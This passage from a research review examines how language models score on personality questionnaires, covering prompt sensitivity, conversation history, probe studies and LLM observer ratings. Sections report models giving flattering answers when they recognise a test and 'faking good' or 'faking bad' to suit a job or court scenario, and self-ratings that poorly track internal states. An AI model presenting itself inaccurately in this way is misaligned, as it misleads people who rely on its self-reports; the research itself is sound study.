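ChatGPT scores as very extraverted when it chooses from lettered options and slightly introverted when it answers with a bare number. For each model, the researchers ran 30 significance tests, comparing each pair of the three original prompts on every trait, and likewise each pair of the three reversed prompts. ChatGPT's scores differed significantly in 29 of the 30 tests, and those of Llama 2 70B, the steadiest model, differed in 19.

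None of these tests compares a prompt with its reversed version, so the evidence on option order comes from the scores themselves. The effect varies by model. On the bare-number prompt, swapping 1 and 5 raised Llama 2 7B's neuroticism score from 2.43 to 4.55. With lettered options, reversing the order changed Llama 2 70B's scores by about 0.1 or less on four of the five traits.

In the table, extraversion and neuroticism oddly rise and fall together, and ChatGPT's other traits mostly follow them. Llama 2 13B, given the lettered options in reverse order, scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items. A model would produce such results if it mostly picked the same option whatever the item, and if nobody reverse-scored the reverse-keyed items. The paper doesn't mention reverse-scoring them. If so, the prompts mainly changed which option the model picked most often, and the answers contained little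 information about any trait.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use these questionnaires to measure a model's personality. They argue that in most tasks one can pick the prompt that gets the most correct answers, but nobody knows the correct answer to "I am the life of the party" for a language model, so there is no reason to prefer one prompt's scores over another's. This is right if the questionnaire is the only evidence. A researcher who also had counts of the model's behavior could prefer the prompt whose scores best predicted those counts.

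### Identical prompts and equivalent prompts

Huang, Jiao and colleagues reported a more favorable result in *On the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2024). They gave the Big Five Inventory to several models in 2,500 configurations, varying the instructions, item wordings, languages and answer formats, and judged the scores reliable.

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, looked at single answers rather than trait scores. They gave seven models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire three times under each of several conditions and counted the items on which all three answers received the same score. In one condition the three prompts were identical. In others they differed in the order of the answer options (original, reversed or scrambled) or in the wording of the instructions. The researchers ran every condition both with each item in a separate prompt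 and as a continuous conversation, in which the model could see its earlier answers. The table shows the percentage of items with three matching scores for five of the models.

| Model | Identical prompts | Options reordered | Options reordered, in conversation | Instructions reworded | Instructions reworded, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 24 | 43 | 26 | 33 |
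| GPT-4 Turbo | 84 | 45 | 91 | 53 | 33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 37 | 41 | 46 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 33 | 36 | 13 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93 | 54 | 67 | 43 | 43 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku repeated all its answers when the prompt stayed the same, but only about a quarter when the order of the options changed. Its answers to reordered options differed by an average of one point on the five-point scale.

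These two results don't contradict each other. Suppose that a trait score is the sum of three parts: the model's average over all reasonable prompts, a shift that belongs to the particular prompt, and a random error that is new in every run. If a researcher uses *P* prompts and runs each one *R* times, the standard error of the mean score is

√(σ²(prompt) / *P* + σ²(run) / (*P* × *R*)),

where σ(prompt) and σ(run) are the typical sizes of the shift and of the random error. Say the shift is typically 0.5 points and the random error 0.05. A thousand runs of one prompt then have a standard error of 0.50, because repetition does nothing about the shift. Ten prompts with a single run each have a standard error of 0.16. At a temperature of zero the random error nearly disappears, so the model repeats itself almost perfectly.

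A study that reports only how closely repeated runs of the same prompt agree has measured a smaller source of error than variation between prompts. The test-retest figures for many models have this limitation. This difference in error is a reason to run many prompts a few times each rather than one prompt many times.

The difference between single answers and trait scores may explain part of the gap between the two studies. The questionnaire that Sandhan and colleagues used has 24 items per trait. If every scored answer moved one point up or down at random, few or none would match, but the trait score would typically move by only 0.2 (1/√24). But averaging doesn't help if a new wording pushes most scored answers in the same direction.

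The models in these studies are now old. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on seven questionnaires about personality, moral views and related attitudes. Each model completed the full set five times in English and five times in Chinese, with every item in a separate prompt. Repeated runs again agreed closely. A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, correctly identified which of the nine models had answered a new run 81 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by guessing. When trained on answers in one language and tested on the other, it still reached up to 78 percent.

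The answers contain something specific to each model, and it partly survives translation. But a model could be recognizable by a habit unrelated to personality. Shao and colleagues found that the pattern of missing answers alone identified the model in 67 to 78 percent of cases.

Shao and colleagues also tried a reworded prompt with the same meaning. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed little, while some other models shifted more, in some cases mainly in one language. They ran the original prompt in April 2026 and the reworded one in June, so updates by the companies that run the models may have caused some of the difference.

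The missing answers also complicate comparisons between models. Even after up to five attempts per item, 13 percent of the items had no valid answer, ranging from 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Across all models, the figure was especially high for items on emotional stability, at 27 percent. Shao and colleagues averaged whatever answers remained, even if there was only one. Two models' scores for emotional stability can therefore come from different items, and a model that gives no valid answer to the awkward ones may look calmer than if it had answered them.

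### Earlier answers as examples

People filling in a questionnaire can remember their earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues consider it artificial to deny this to a model, since models in use see the conversation so far. They found that keeping earlier answers in view usually made the three runs more alike. When the options were reordered, the share of GPT-4 Turbo's scores that matched rose from 45 to 91 percent. There were exceptions, and seeing its earlier answers made the same model less consistent when the instructions changed.

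The improvement is weaker evidence of a stable personality than it seems, because language models tend to continue patterns in their prompt, and a list of answered items is such a pattern. To see how much the models relied on it, Sandhan and colleagues falsified the history so that every earlier answer was (C), the neutral option. The models had normally chosen (C) for two or three of the 120 items. With the false history, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely, so for these two models the earlier answers evidently outweighed the items' content.

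Keeping the history also changed the scores, most of all for the two GPT models. Each version of the test gave fairly consistent profiles, but the profiles differed between versions. To test which version was more accurate, Sandhan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo play 32 fictional characters whose traits people had already rated. Keeping the history reduced the mean error from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4 Turbo. This was a small improvement, and neither version was very accurate, since random answers had an error of 8.21.

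Tosato and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), found less benefit from keeping the conversation history, which sometimes made answers more variable. Having a model reason before it answered sometimes had the same effect. They tested some 25 openly available models, ranging from one billion to several hundred billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). Changing the order of the questions alone shifted scores considerably. Larger models were only somewhat steadier, and even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 on five-point scales.

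The two findings about history may be compatible. In their main comparison, Sandhan and colleagues kept the questions in the same order in all three runs, so each run built up a similar history. Changing the order changes the history, so a model that relies on its earlier answers can drift in a different direction each time. Their test of question order fits this explanation. The profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the models that had followed the false history completely, shifted when the order changed, especially when all the items for one trait were grouped together. The GPT models' profiles stayed stable, as people's do.

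### Places and life events

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing a situation to a model changes its scores. They gave the NEO-FFI, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire with a maximum score of 60 per trait, to four models and two agent frameworks (software that runs a model with additional instructions and memory). After a neutral baseline, they told the model that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or was going through one of six life events, such as getting married or losing a job.

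The baseline scores were repeatable across runs. The ICC for a single run, treating runs as raters, was .96 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, .87 for Claude Sonnet 4 and .67 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Yu and colleagues automatically repeated any set of runs whose average had an ICC of .8 or less.

Some situations changed the scores a lot. In the divorce situation, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, or about one point per item. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14 points. AutoGen, an agent framework running on GPT-4o-mini, changed the most. Its conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several situations, while GPT-4o-mini on its own typically lost about 2. AutoGen's repeated runs in these situations still agreed at .91, so it gave similarly low scores each time.

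These shifts may not be measurement errors. The prompt included the model's earlier scores, instructed it to immerse itself fully in the situation, and stated that the place and the event might influence its reactions. People asked to answer as if they had just divorced would presumably change their answers too. The experiment shows that models follow such instructions to different degrees, which matters for role-play. It is weaker evidence about an assistant whose user mentions a divorce, because that assistant isn't asked to treat the divorce as its own.

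Yu and colleagues conclude that models overreact to life events compared with people, but their figures don't let us compare the size of the reactions. For Claude Sonnet 4 and divorce, their coefficient table lists an average change of 0.07, close to the human 0.05, while the text reports drops of more than 12 points on two traits. They don't reconcile these figures.

### Answers that look good

Questionnaires may bring out social desirability bias in models as they do in people. *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys* (Salecha and colleagues, 2024) tested this by varying how many items a model saw at once. The reasoning was that a long list is easier to recognize as a personality test than a single statement. As the number of items rose, scores moved toward the desirable end of each trait, such as higher extraversion and lower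 neuroticism. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.20 standard deviations of the human distribution, a very large effect. Reversing the items reduced the bias but didn't remove it, so acquiescence can't be the whole explanation.

It is less clear whether the models "detect" a test. A longer list also gives the model more of its own answers to be consistent with, as in the experiments with conversation history. That could make a profile more extreme, but wouldn't by itself explain why it becomes more flattering. In practice, a score from items asked one at a time isn't comparable with a score from the same items asked together.

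Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, gave seven models a reason to look good or bad. They measured three disagreeable traits known as the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism (cynical, strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy. At baseline, they told the models that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. To encourage "faking good", they described either an application for a job at a psychological treatment center or a court evaluation to help decide on an early return to society. For "faking bad", the job was a senior post that involved decisions harmful to employees, and the court evaluation could lead to treatment instead of a harsh sentence. They did not tell the models how to answer in any of these prompts.

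Most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism fell in the first pair of conditions and rose in the second, and the job descriptions generally had more effect than the court cases. Psychopathy scores changed less predictably, partly because several models already scored close to zero. In a further experiment, when the prompt for the job assessment openly asked for a ruthless profile, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. So low baseline scores don't mean that the models were unable to give high-scoring answers.

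A model can produce this result just by continuing the text as a plausible applicant would, without wanting the job. The design is also limited because each condition had only one wording, and rewording alone can change scores. But arbitrary wording effects would be equally likely to raise or lower scores, and most of these shifts went in the direction the situation called for.

### Graded answers and forced choices

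Popa and colleagues' test, called TRAIT, uses a forced-choice format instead of a Likert scale, so the respondent has to pick one option and can't rate each separately. The test has about 1,000 items per trait. Each item describes an everyday situation and offers four responses, two typical of people high on the trait and two typical of people low on it. The score is the percentage of "high" responses.

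Forced choice removes acquiescence, since there is no statement to agree with, and it has no neutral midpoint. A model can still choose the first option more often, but Popa and colleagues randomized the order, which keeps this bias from pushing the score in one direction.

The forced-choice format does not in itself prevent flattering answers. If one response is kind and another is callous, a respondent who wants to look good can see which to choose, just as on a Likert scale. The large shifts in the faking study came from forced-choice items. Popa and colleagues didn't give the same models a Likert version, so their results can't show whether TRAIT reduced the distortion.

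Another version of forced choice deals with this problem more directly. Test designers pair statements about *different* traits that sound equally attractive, for example "I keep my promises" and "I make friends easily", and ask which describes the respondent better. Wanting to look good then gives the respondent no reason to choose one statement over the other.

The drawback is that simple scores become relative. A point given to conscientiousness can't also go to extraversion, so the five trait scores always add up to the same total. If they vary equally, their average correlation has to be −1/(5 − 1) = −.25, whatever the respondents are like. Such scores can show that a language model is more conscientious than extraverted, but not that it is more conscientious than another model. More elaborate statistical methods can recover scores that can be compared between models, but only if enough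 different respondents have taken the test, and there are few language models to test.

### What a numeric self-rating tracks

Unlike the studies above, which compare answers with other answers, *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared a model's answers with its internal activity. The procedure was much like a questionnaire, but it asked about passing states (happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity) instead of lasting traits. At each turn of a conversation, the model was asked to rate a state, such as how happy it was, from 0 to 9.

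Martorell and Bianchi built probes for the internal measure. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. They recorded the activations while a model answered neutral questions under an instruction to be happy, and again under an instruction to be sad. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of activations, and the position of any later activation along it is the probe's score. To check the probes, they pushed the activations one way or the other along this direction while the model wrote. Another model, acting as judge, picked out the happier response more often than chance, and the same was true for every state and every model.

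They then generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and read the probes both over the model's last response before the rating question and at the start of its answer to that question. Ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores from before the question. A difference of one standard deviation in those scores went with a difference of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. For probe scores from the start of the answer, the range was 0.09 to 0.33. Over the ten turns, average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell.

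Asking the model how it feels moved the probes' scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point before an ordinary reply. Asking about the length of its previous response moved them just as far. Asking a model how it feels therefore mostly gives information about its activations after the question, rather than about the conversation that came before.

The ratings weren't arbitrary, though. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations toward "happy" or "interested", the rating changed in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the ratings were not specific to the state being rated, and in questionnaire terms they had poor discriminant validity. The rating was most closely related to its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and picking among the four probes at random would give 8. A stricter comparison found slightly more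 specificity than chance. Larger models did no better at matching a rating to its own probe. The models' ratings of themselves were also almost as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant".

The study doesn't settle the matter for personality questionnaires. A good answer to "I make friends easily" should reflect a general tendency, so it shouldn't depend much on the model's state a moment earlier. The probes are also imperfect, and the one after the question reads the same activations that produce the rating, so part of the stronger relation may come from detecting the number the model is about to give. The models were small by current standards. Each question had only one wording, and because wording matters so much elsewhere, it's unclear how well the exact figures would hold for another.

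## Several LLM observers rating one LLM agent

Psychologists who distrust a self-report can ask people who know the subject, and Huang and Hadfi did the same with simulated people. They had GPT-4o agents with assigned profiles talk to other GPT-4o agents, which played their friends, relatives and coworkers. The subjects then filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and the observers filled one in about the subjects. Huang and Hadfi conclude that the observers' ratings agree with human judgments better than the self-reports do. Their data support this for some traits, but only the observers had read the conversations when they gave their ratings.

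### Setting up the conversations

The main experiment had 100 subject agents. Each had a common American first name, a matching gender, an age between 15 and 80, and a level from 1 to 6 on each Big Five trait. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025), a study of simulated negotiations with profiles worded the same way, describes the six levels as two directions with three degrees each. No level is therefore neutral, and levels 3 and 4 lean slightly in opposite directions.

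Huang and Hadfi put the levels into words using 70 pairs of opposite adjectives, with modifiers such as "very" and "a bit". For each agent, they randomly picked three adjectives per trait that fit the level, shuffled all 15 together, and told the agent to reflect these traits in its responses. Two agents with the same level of extraversion could therefore be given different adjectives for it.

Every agent had 15 observers: five friends, five relatives and five coworkers. Each observer had a name, age and gender but no assigned personality. GPT-4o made up a relationship for each agent-observer pair, such as mentor and mentee, and then wrote five everyday situations for them. It was instructed to write concrete situations in which the agent's personality could be observed, without assuming what that personality was.

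The two agents acted out each situation as a dialogue. The observer spoke first, and the dialogue ended when both agents indicated that it was over. This produced 75 dialogues per subject and 7,500 in total.

Afterwards the subject and its observers filled in the 50-item questionnaire, one item per prompt. Observers rated how accurately each statement described the subject, and the researchers averaged the scores from all 15 observers. Simulating and rating one subject cost about $2.90.

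The subject and the observers had different information. The self-report prompt contained the 15 adjectives but none of the dialogues, while each observer's prompt contained its own five dialogues with the subject but not the adjectives.

### One agent from profile to ratings

Ethan, a 29-year-old, had the lowest possible levels of openness and agreeableness. One of his observers was Jacob, his 52-year-old mentor at work. In one situation, Jacob had to divide a project's resources and asked Ethan what he thought, stressing the team's well-being.

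Ethan answers that he isn't very good at this kind of thing. He says he would stick with what they already do, because trying something new usually isn't worth the risk, and apologizes for not being more help. Jacob assures him that his view is valuable and suggests checking in with the team. Ethan thinks that might work if it doesn't get too complicated, and Jacob agrees completely.

| Trait | Assigned level (1 to 6) | Self-report (1 to 5) | Jacob's rating | Mean of 15 observers |
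|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Agreeableness | 1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Neuroticism | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The observers' ratings reflect Ethan's low openness and extraversion, but not his low agreeableness. They rate his agreeableness exactly in the middle of the scale. That seems reasonable for this dialogue, because Ethan is meek, though not very helpful, and Jacob is so polite that they have nothing to quarrel over. Huang and Hadfi also find that Ethan's behavior doesn't show the extreme disagreeableness in his self-report.

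### Agreement with the profile and with people

To get human ratings for comparison, Huang and Hadfi recruited native English speakers online. Each rater read five dialogues between a subject and one observer, then filled in the same 50 items about the subject. The researchers collected 16 samples, with two raters each, and averaged the two raters' scores.

The table shows Spearman correlations, which use only the order of the scores. The last column is an ordinary correlation between the two human raters.

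| Trait | Profile and self-report | Profile and observers | People and self-report | People and observers | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .97 | .55 | −.25 | .48 | .31 |
| Conscientiousness | .95 | .85 | .47 | .43 | .69 |
| Extraversion | .95 | .84 | .79 | .76 | .73 |
| Agreeableness | .94 | .84 | .63 | .85 | .59 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .86 | .22 | .42 | .45 |

On every trait, self-reports match the assigned profile better than the LLM observers' ratings do. The observers' ratings match human ratings better than self-reports do on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, and about equally well on extraversion and conscientiousness.

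Sixteen samples are very few for such comparisons. On openness, the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly −.02 to .79 for the observers' .48 and −.66 to .28 for the self-reports' −.25. Huang and Hadfi read the negative figure as a reversal of the ranking, but it is also compatible with no relation. The difference between .48 and −.25 is probably too large to be chance. The differences of .03 on extraversion and .04 on conscientiousness are negligible.

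It also isn't clear how many people took part. Huang and Hadfi's earlier version, from May 2025, describes recruiting 16 raters in all, which doesn't fit two raters for each of 16 samples, yet both versions report the same correlations. The published paper doesn't specify whether the human ratings were compared with the one observer in those dialogues or with the average of all 15.

The results for conscientiousness are the most puzzling. Two people who read the same dialogues agreed at .69, so the dialogues evidently gave readers some shared basis for rating the trait. Agreement with these human ratings was no higher than .47 for either the self-reports or the LLM observers' ratings, yet those two agreed with each other at about .90. GPT-4o produced both, so both may reflect an idea of conscientious behavior that human readers don't have.

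Huang and Hadfi repeated the experiment with two open models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B. These are the correlations with human ratings:

| Trait | Qwen2.5, self-report | Qwen2.5, observers | Llama 3, self-report | Llama 3, observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.16 | .55 | −.23 | .44 |
| Conscientiousness | .32 | .61 | .41 | .45 |
| Extraversion | .76 | .90 | .78 | .60 |
| Agreeableness | .52 | .80 | .58 | .78 |
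| Neuroticism | .15 | .25 | .05 | .59 |

Observer ratings agree with human ratings more closely than self-reports do on all five traits with Qwen2.5 and on four with Llama 3. These findings may support the main result less than they appear to, because the paper mentions only one set of 16 human-rated samples and doesn't explain how they relate to these two models. If the same human ratings were used for all three models, a fluke in them would affect all three results.

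The observers' scores were also closer than the self-reports to people's scores in absolute terms, on every trait and for every model. For GPT-4o's agreeableness, the average distance was 0.47 points for observers and 1.19 for self-reports. This is the paper's most uniform result, but absolute distance favors moderate ratings whether or not they are informative. Suppose people rate three agents 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and the agents rate themselves 1, 3 and 5. The self-reports have the order right but are off by 1 point on average. An observer who gives all three a 3 doesn't distinguish between them but is off by only 0.33 on average.

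### What the self-report matches

The agents could have produced the correlations of .93 to .97 between profile and self-report just by repeating the adjectives in their prompts, so these high correlations do not establish validity. Huang and Hadfi themselves regard the self-reports as mostly a reflection of the persona prompt.

They could have added a simple control in which a model without a persona reads the 15 adjectives and fills in the questionnaire for a person who fits them. If those answers matched the profile as closely as the self-report did, at about .95, being the subject would have contributed nothing to the self-report's accuracy.

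The missing dialogues cause a similar problem for the comparison with human ratings. The human raters and the observers had read the dialogues, whereas the agents rated themselves from a list of adjectives. We would expect two readers of the dialogues to agree better with each other than with anyone who had read only the list. A fairer test would show the agent its own dialogues before it rated itself. If its ratings then moved toward the human ones, the problem would be the missing information rather than self-report itself.

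A default model has no adjectives to repeat, so this experiment doesn't show how accurate its self-report would be.

The self-reports contain a little more than the assigned levels. If the levels were the only link between self-reports and observer ratings, the two would correlate at roughly the product of their correlations with the levels. That product is .95 × .85 = .81 for conscientiousness and .97 × .55 = .53 for openness. The actual correlations were about .90 and .65, and those for the other three traits also exceeded their products, by around .05.

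The likely reason is that a level only roughly summarizes the prompt. Agents at the same level had different adjectives, and an adjective chosen for one trait can affect another. Ethan's conscientiousness level was 4, slightly above the middle, but he and his observers both rated it 2.6, slightly below. Perhaps his adjectives for low openness and agreeableness made him sound careless in both the questionnaire and conversation. If so, the self-report would help predict how the character comes across, but only because the prompt shapes both. The excess could also arise if GPT-4o consistently associates certain traits with each other, whether it is playing the agent or rating it.

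### From one observer to fifteen

Huang and Hadfi drew random groups of 1 to 15 observers for each subject to find out how many observers are enough. They correlated each group's average rating with the assigned profile and with the self-report.

Adding observers raised the correlations most for conscientiousness. They rose sharply up to five observers, then settled at about .85 with the profile and .90 with the self-report. The correlations for extraversion and agreeableness rose to about .85. Those for neuroticism fluctuated at first and reached .85 with more than seven observers. Those for openness barely improved, staying at about .60 with the profile and .65 with the self-report. Based on these curves, Huang and Hadfi recommend five to seven observers for practical use.

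A curve of this shape is what averaging normally produces. Suppose a single observer correlates with some standard at *r*₁, and any two observers correlate with each other at ρ. The average of *k* observers then correlates with the standard at

*r*ₖ = *r*₁ × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)).

With *r*₁ = .67 and ρ = .60, the correlation is .81 for five observers, .83 for seven and .85 for fifteen. Most of the gain comes from the first few observers, but there is no number at which it stops, and it levels off later when the observers agree less. If ρ were .30, going from seven to fifteen observers would raise the correlation by about 7 percent instead of 2.

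Huang and Hadfi point out that people's closest social circle also has about five members. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since the formula gives the same kind of curve for thermometers.

A more practical problem is that neither standard came from people. The curves show how many GPT-4o observers it takes to recover what a GPT-4o prompt specified, or what GPT-4o answered about itself. They don't show whether a fifth or sixth observer brings the average closer to what people would think. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports that, on a trait called responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at .53 with LLM judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's ratings. A researcher who added judges until they agreed well with the self-reports would have been matching a standard that was only weakly related to people's ratings.

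The study also may not have averaged 15 separate opinions. All the observers were the same model, answering at a temperature of zero. Apart from name, age and gender, they differed only in the dialogues they had read, which varied much more. Human observers disagree about someone largely because each has a settled view of that person, and these observers had no such history. Adding an observer may therefore help mostly because it adds five more dialogues.

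This would be easy to check by comparing one observer who reads 25 dialogues with five observers who all read the same five dialogues. If the single observer did better, researchers could collect more conversations instead of inventing additional observers, such as cousins of the agent.

### Hard-to-see traits

Huang and Hadfi explain the poor results for openness by its low visibility, since imagination and curiosity are partly private. This explanation fits the research on people but not the result for neuroticism. Worry is also hard to see in people, yet the observers' ratings of neuroticism correlated with the profile at .86, the highest of any trait.

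Unlike people, these agents exist only as text, and they had explicit instructions to show their traits in it, so an anxious one presumably says that it is anxious. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. GPT-5.2 agents held dialogues in different roles and with different traits specified in the prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them. Whether the prompt specified high neuroticism accounted for 93 percent of the variation in neuroticism ratings.

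Openness depended more on the situation. The agent's role (chat partner, salesperson or customer) accounted for 42 percent of the variation in openness ratings, and the personality instruction for 25 percent. Agents seemed more open in free conversation than when buying or selling electronics. *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (2025) also found that agents expressed openness least accurately of all the traits, with at most 51 percent accuracy. That study estimated traits from word counts instead of an LLM judge's ratings, so the difficulty is less likely to lie only in how models rate openness.

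A discussion of project resources may give an agent little chance to be imaginative. More observers won't change that if their scenarios are equally practical. Huang and Hadfi acknowledge that their scenarios may not fully bring out openness.

### Friends, relatives and coworkers

The observer's relationship to the subject affected ratings of two traits. Coworkers rated the subjects as slightly more conscientious than friends and relatives did, and relatives rated them as more agreeable than coworkers did. Huang and Hadfi suggest that people in different relationships see different sides of a person and give weight to different traits.

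The first part of this explanation is more plausible than the second. A simulated cousin has no childhood memories of the subject. The relationship determines which situations the pair act out and how they talk to each other, but Huang and Hadfi's published rating prompt doesn't mention it. The coworker who rates the subject is the same model as the cousin, given different dialogues, so the difference in ratings probably comes from the subject's behavior. In the experiment by Nagao and colleagues, where the judge had no relationship with anyone, agents without a specified personality also came across as more conscientious in a sales conversation than in a casual chat.

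These effects are less certain than the paper's other results. In the May 2025 version, only openness and conscientiousness differed by relationship, and agreeableness was about equally high in all three groups. Only the higher conscientiousness ratings from coworkers appear in both versions.

The observer also influences the behavior it later rates, because it is the agent's conversation partner. *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* found that GPT-4o expressed its assigned agreeableness with 65 to 68 percent accuracy when its partner was GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3, but only 52 percent when its partner was a DeepSeek model. Every partner in the multi-observer study was GPT-4o with no assigned personality, and if Jacob is typical, they were all patient and encouraging. Ethan might have been much ruder if his mentor had been rude to him.

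*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) objects more broadly that the judge in such studies sees only conversation that the researchers elicited for it. It proposes looking for traits in records of work that agents have already done instead.

### Why observers find the agents nicer

On average, observers rated the subjects' agreeableness 0.91 points higher than the subjects did. The standardized difference (Cohen's *d*, the gap divided by the standard deviation) was 1.07, compared with 0.26 between people's self-ratings and ratings by those close to them. Observers also rated conscientiousness higher, by 0.39 points (*d* = 0.46). The gaps on the other three traits were at most 0.20 points and not statistically significant.

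The agreeableness gap appeared with all three models, though the gaps were generally smaller with Llama 3. It also remained under a more neutral persona prompt, under a reversed answer scale, and when all 50 items were in one prompt. Changes like these can shift a model's self-report considerably. The gap may have persisted because a shift that affects self-reports and observer reports equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

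Huang and Hadfi attribute the gap to a bias in the self-reports. They speculate that it comes from alignment training, in which developers train a model to behave as users prefer. But it would be odd if training a model to please people made it describe itself as less agreeable. It seems more likely that the self-report follows the prompt, as it does for the other traits, and that the agent acts nicer than its prompt specifies.

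On agreeableness, the GPT-4o observers' ratings were 0.91 points above the self-reports and within 0.47 points of the human ratings on average. If the 16 human-rated samples are typical, people must also have rated the agents at least 0.44 points (0.91 − 0.47) more agreeable than the agents rated themselves. So overly generous GPT-4o observers could explain some of the gap, but not all of it.

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that models have trouble playing unpleasant characters. A range of models played 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and LLM raters deducted points for inconsistencies with each character's traits. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came between flawed but good characters and egoists, where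 the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT lost 0.41 points.

This supports the idea that GPT-4o didn't fully play its disagreeable profiles, but it doesn't show that the model is always too kind. Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced subtle malice with plain aggression, which an observer would be unlikely to rate as agreeable. Their scores also come only from LLM raters.

The results from Nagao and colleagues also fit, though less directly. Specifying high agreeableness accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in agreeableness ratings. One explanation is that GPT-5.2 is already so agreeable by default that the instruction changed little. Nagao and colleagues didn't test low agreeableness, which would have been more informative here.

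Splitting the gap by assigned level would help decide between the explanations. If the agents can't play disagreeable characters, the gap should be large at level 1 and close to zero at level 6. If the observers are lenient or the self-reports are too low, the gap should be more even across the range, at least until the ratings reach the top of the scale.

Someone building a simulated difficult customer to train sales staff could check the persona with a questionnaire, get a suitably low agreeableness score, and still end up with a customer who apologizes.

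### The assigned profile or human ratings as the criterion

Whether self-reports or observer reports are more valid in this study depends mainly on the criterion. The assigned profile favors self-reports because the agent had that profile in its prompt, while human ratings of dialogues favor observer reports because the observers, like the human raters, had read dialogues.

The correlation between the profile and the observers' ratings, .55 to .86, is the most informative result in the study. The observers never saw the adjectives, so they could only have picked up the profile from the conversations, and the persona prompts must have changed how the agents talked. But when the correlation is low, as for openness, we can't tell whether the agent failed to express the trait or the observers failed to notice it.

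Ratings by human readers could separate these two possibilities. Huang and Hadfi don't report how well people's ratings matched the assigned profile, but the self-reports followed the profile so closely that they can be used in its place. Measured against the self-reports, people recovered extraversion well (.79), agreeableness fairly well (.63), neuroticism barely (.22) and openness not at all (−.25). The GPT-4o observers, however, matched the assigned neuroticism at .86 and the assigned openness at .55.

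The observers' advantage may come from reading more, since 15 of them read 75 dialogues in total and each person read five. They may also be better than people at recognizing how GPT-4o writes an anxious or unimaginative character, because they are the same model. If so, a high correlation between their ratings and the profile would overstate how visible the trait is to users. Nagao and colleagues used a different company's model as the rater to avoid favoring a model's own style, but they still caution that agreement between LLM judges doesn't make their ratings equivalent to human ones.

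The assigned profile is the right criterion for judging whether a model understood a persona prompt, but judging how an agent will come across to its users requires the users' own impressions. Sixteen samples are too few to choose a method for that second purpose.

*FATE-5* (2026), a study of ways to set a model's Big Five traits, reports questionnaire scores and expressed personality separately. To measure expressed personality, an evaluator reads a dialogue between two agents and picks the agent that shows more of a given trait. Three models from different companies served as evaluators, and people judged 50 of the dialogues by the same criteria. The human judgments were consistent, with a split-half reliability of .90 after excluding the 5 percent of cases in which a rater answered "I don't know".

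Choosing between two agents is easier than rating one on a scale, and the result doesn't depend on whether the evaluator is generally strict or lenient. But the choice shows only which agent has more of the trait, not whether either matches its profile. If both agents were far too nice for their profiles, the evaluator could still correctly pick the nicer one, and an agreeableness gap like the one in Huang and Hadfi's study would go unnoticed.

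## Self-reports and observer ratings over a long conversation

Huang and Hadfi's agents described themselves only once, but a simulated student or patient has to stay in character for a whole session. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) therefore collected a self-report and observer ratings at three points in each conversation. The models played adults with different degrees of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

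### Two forms of one scale

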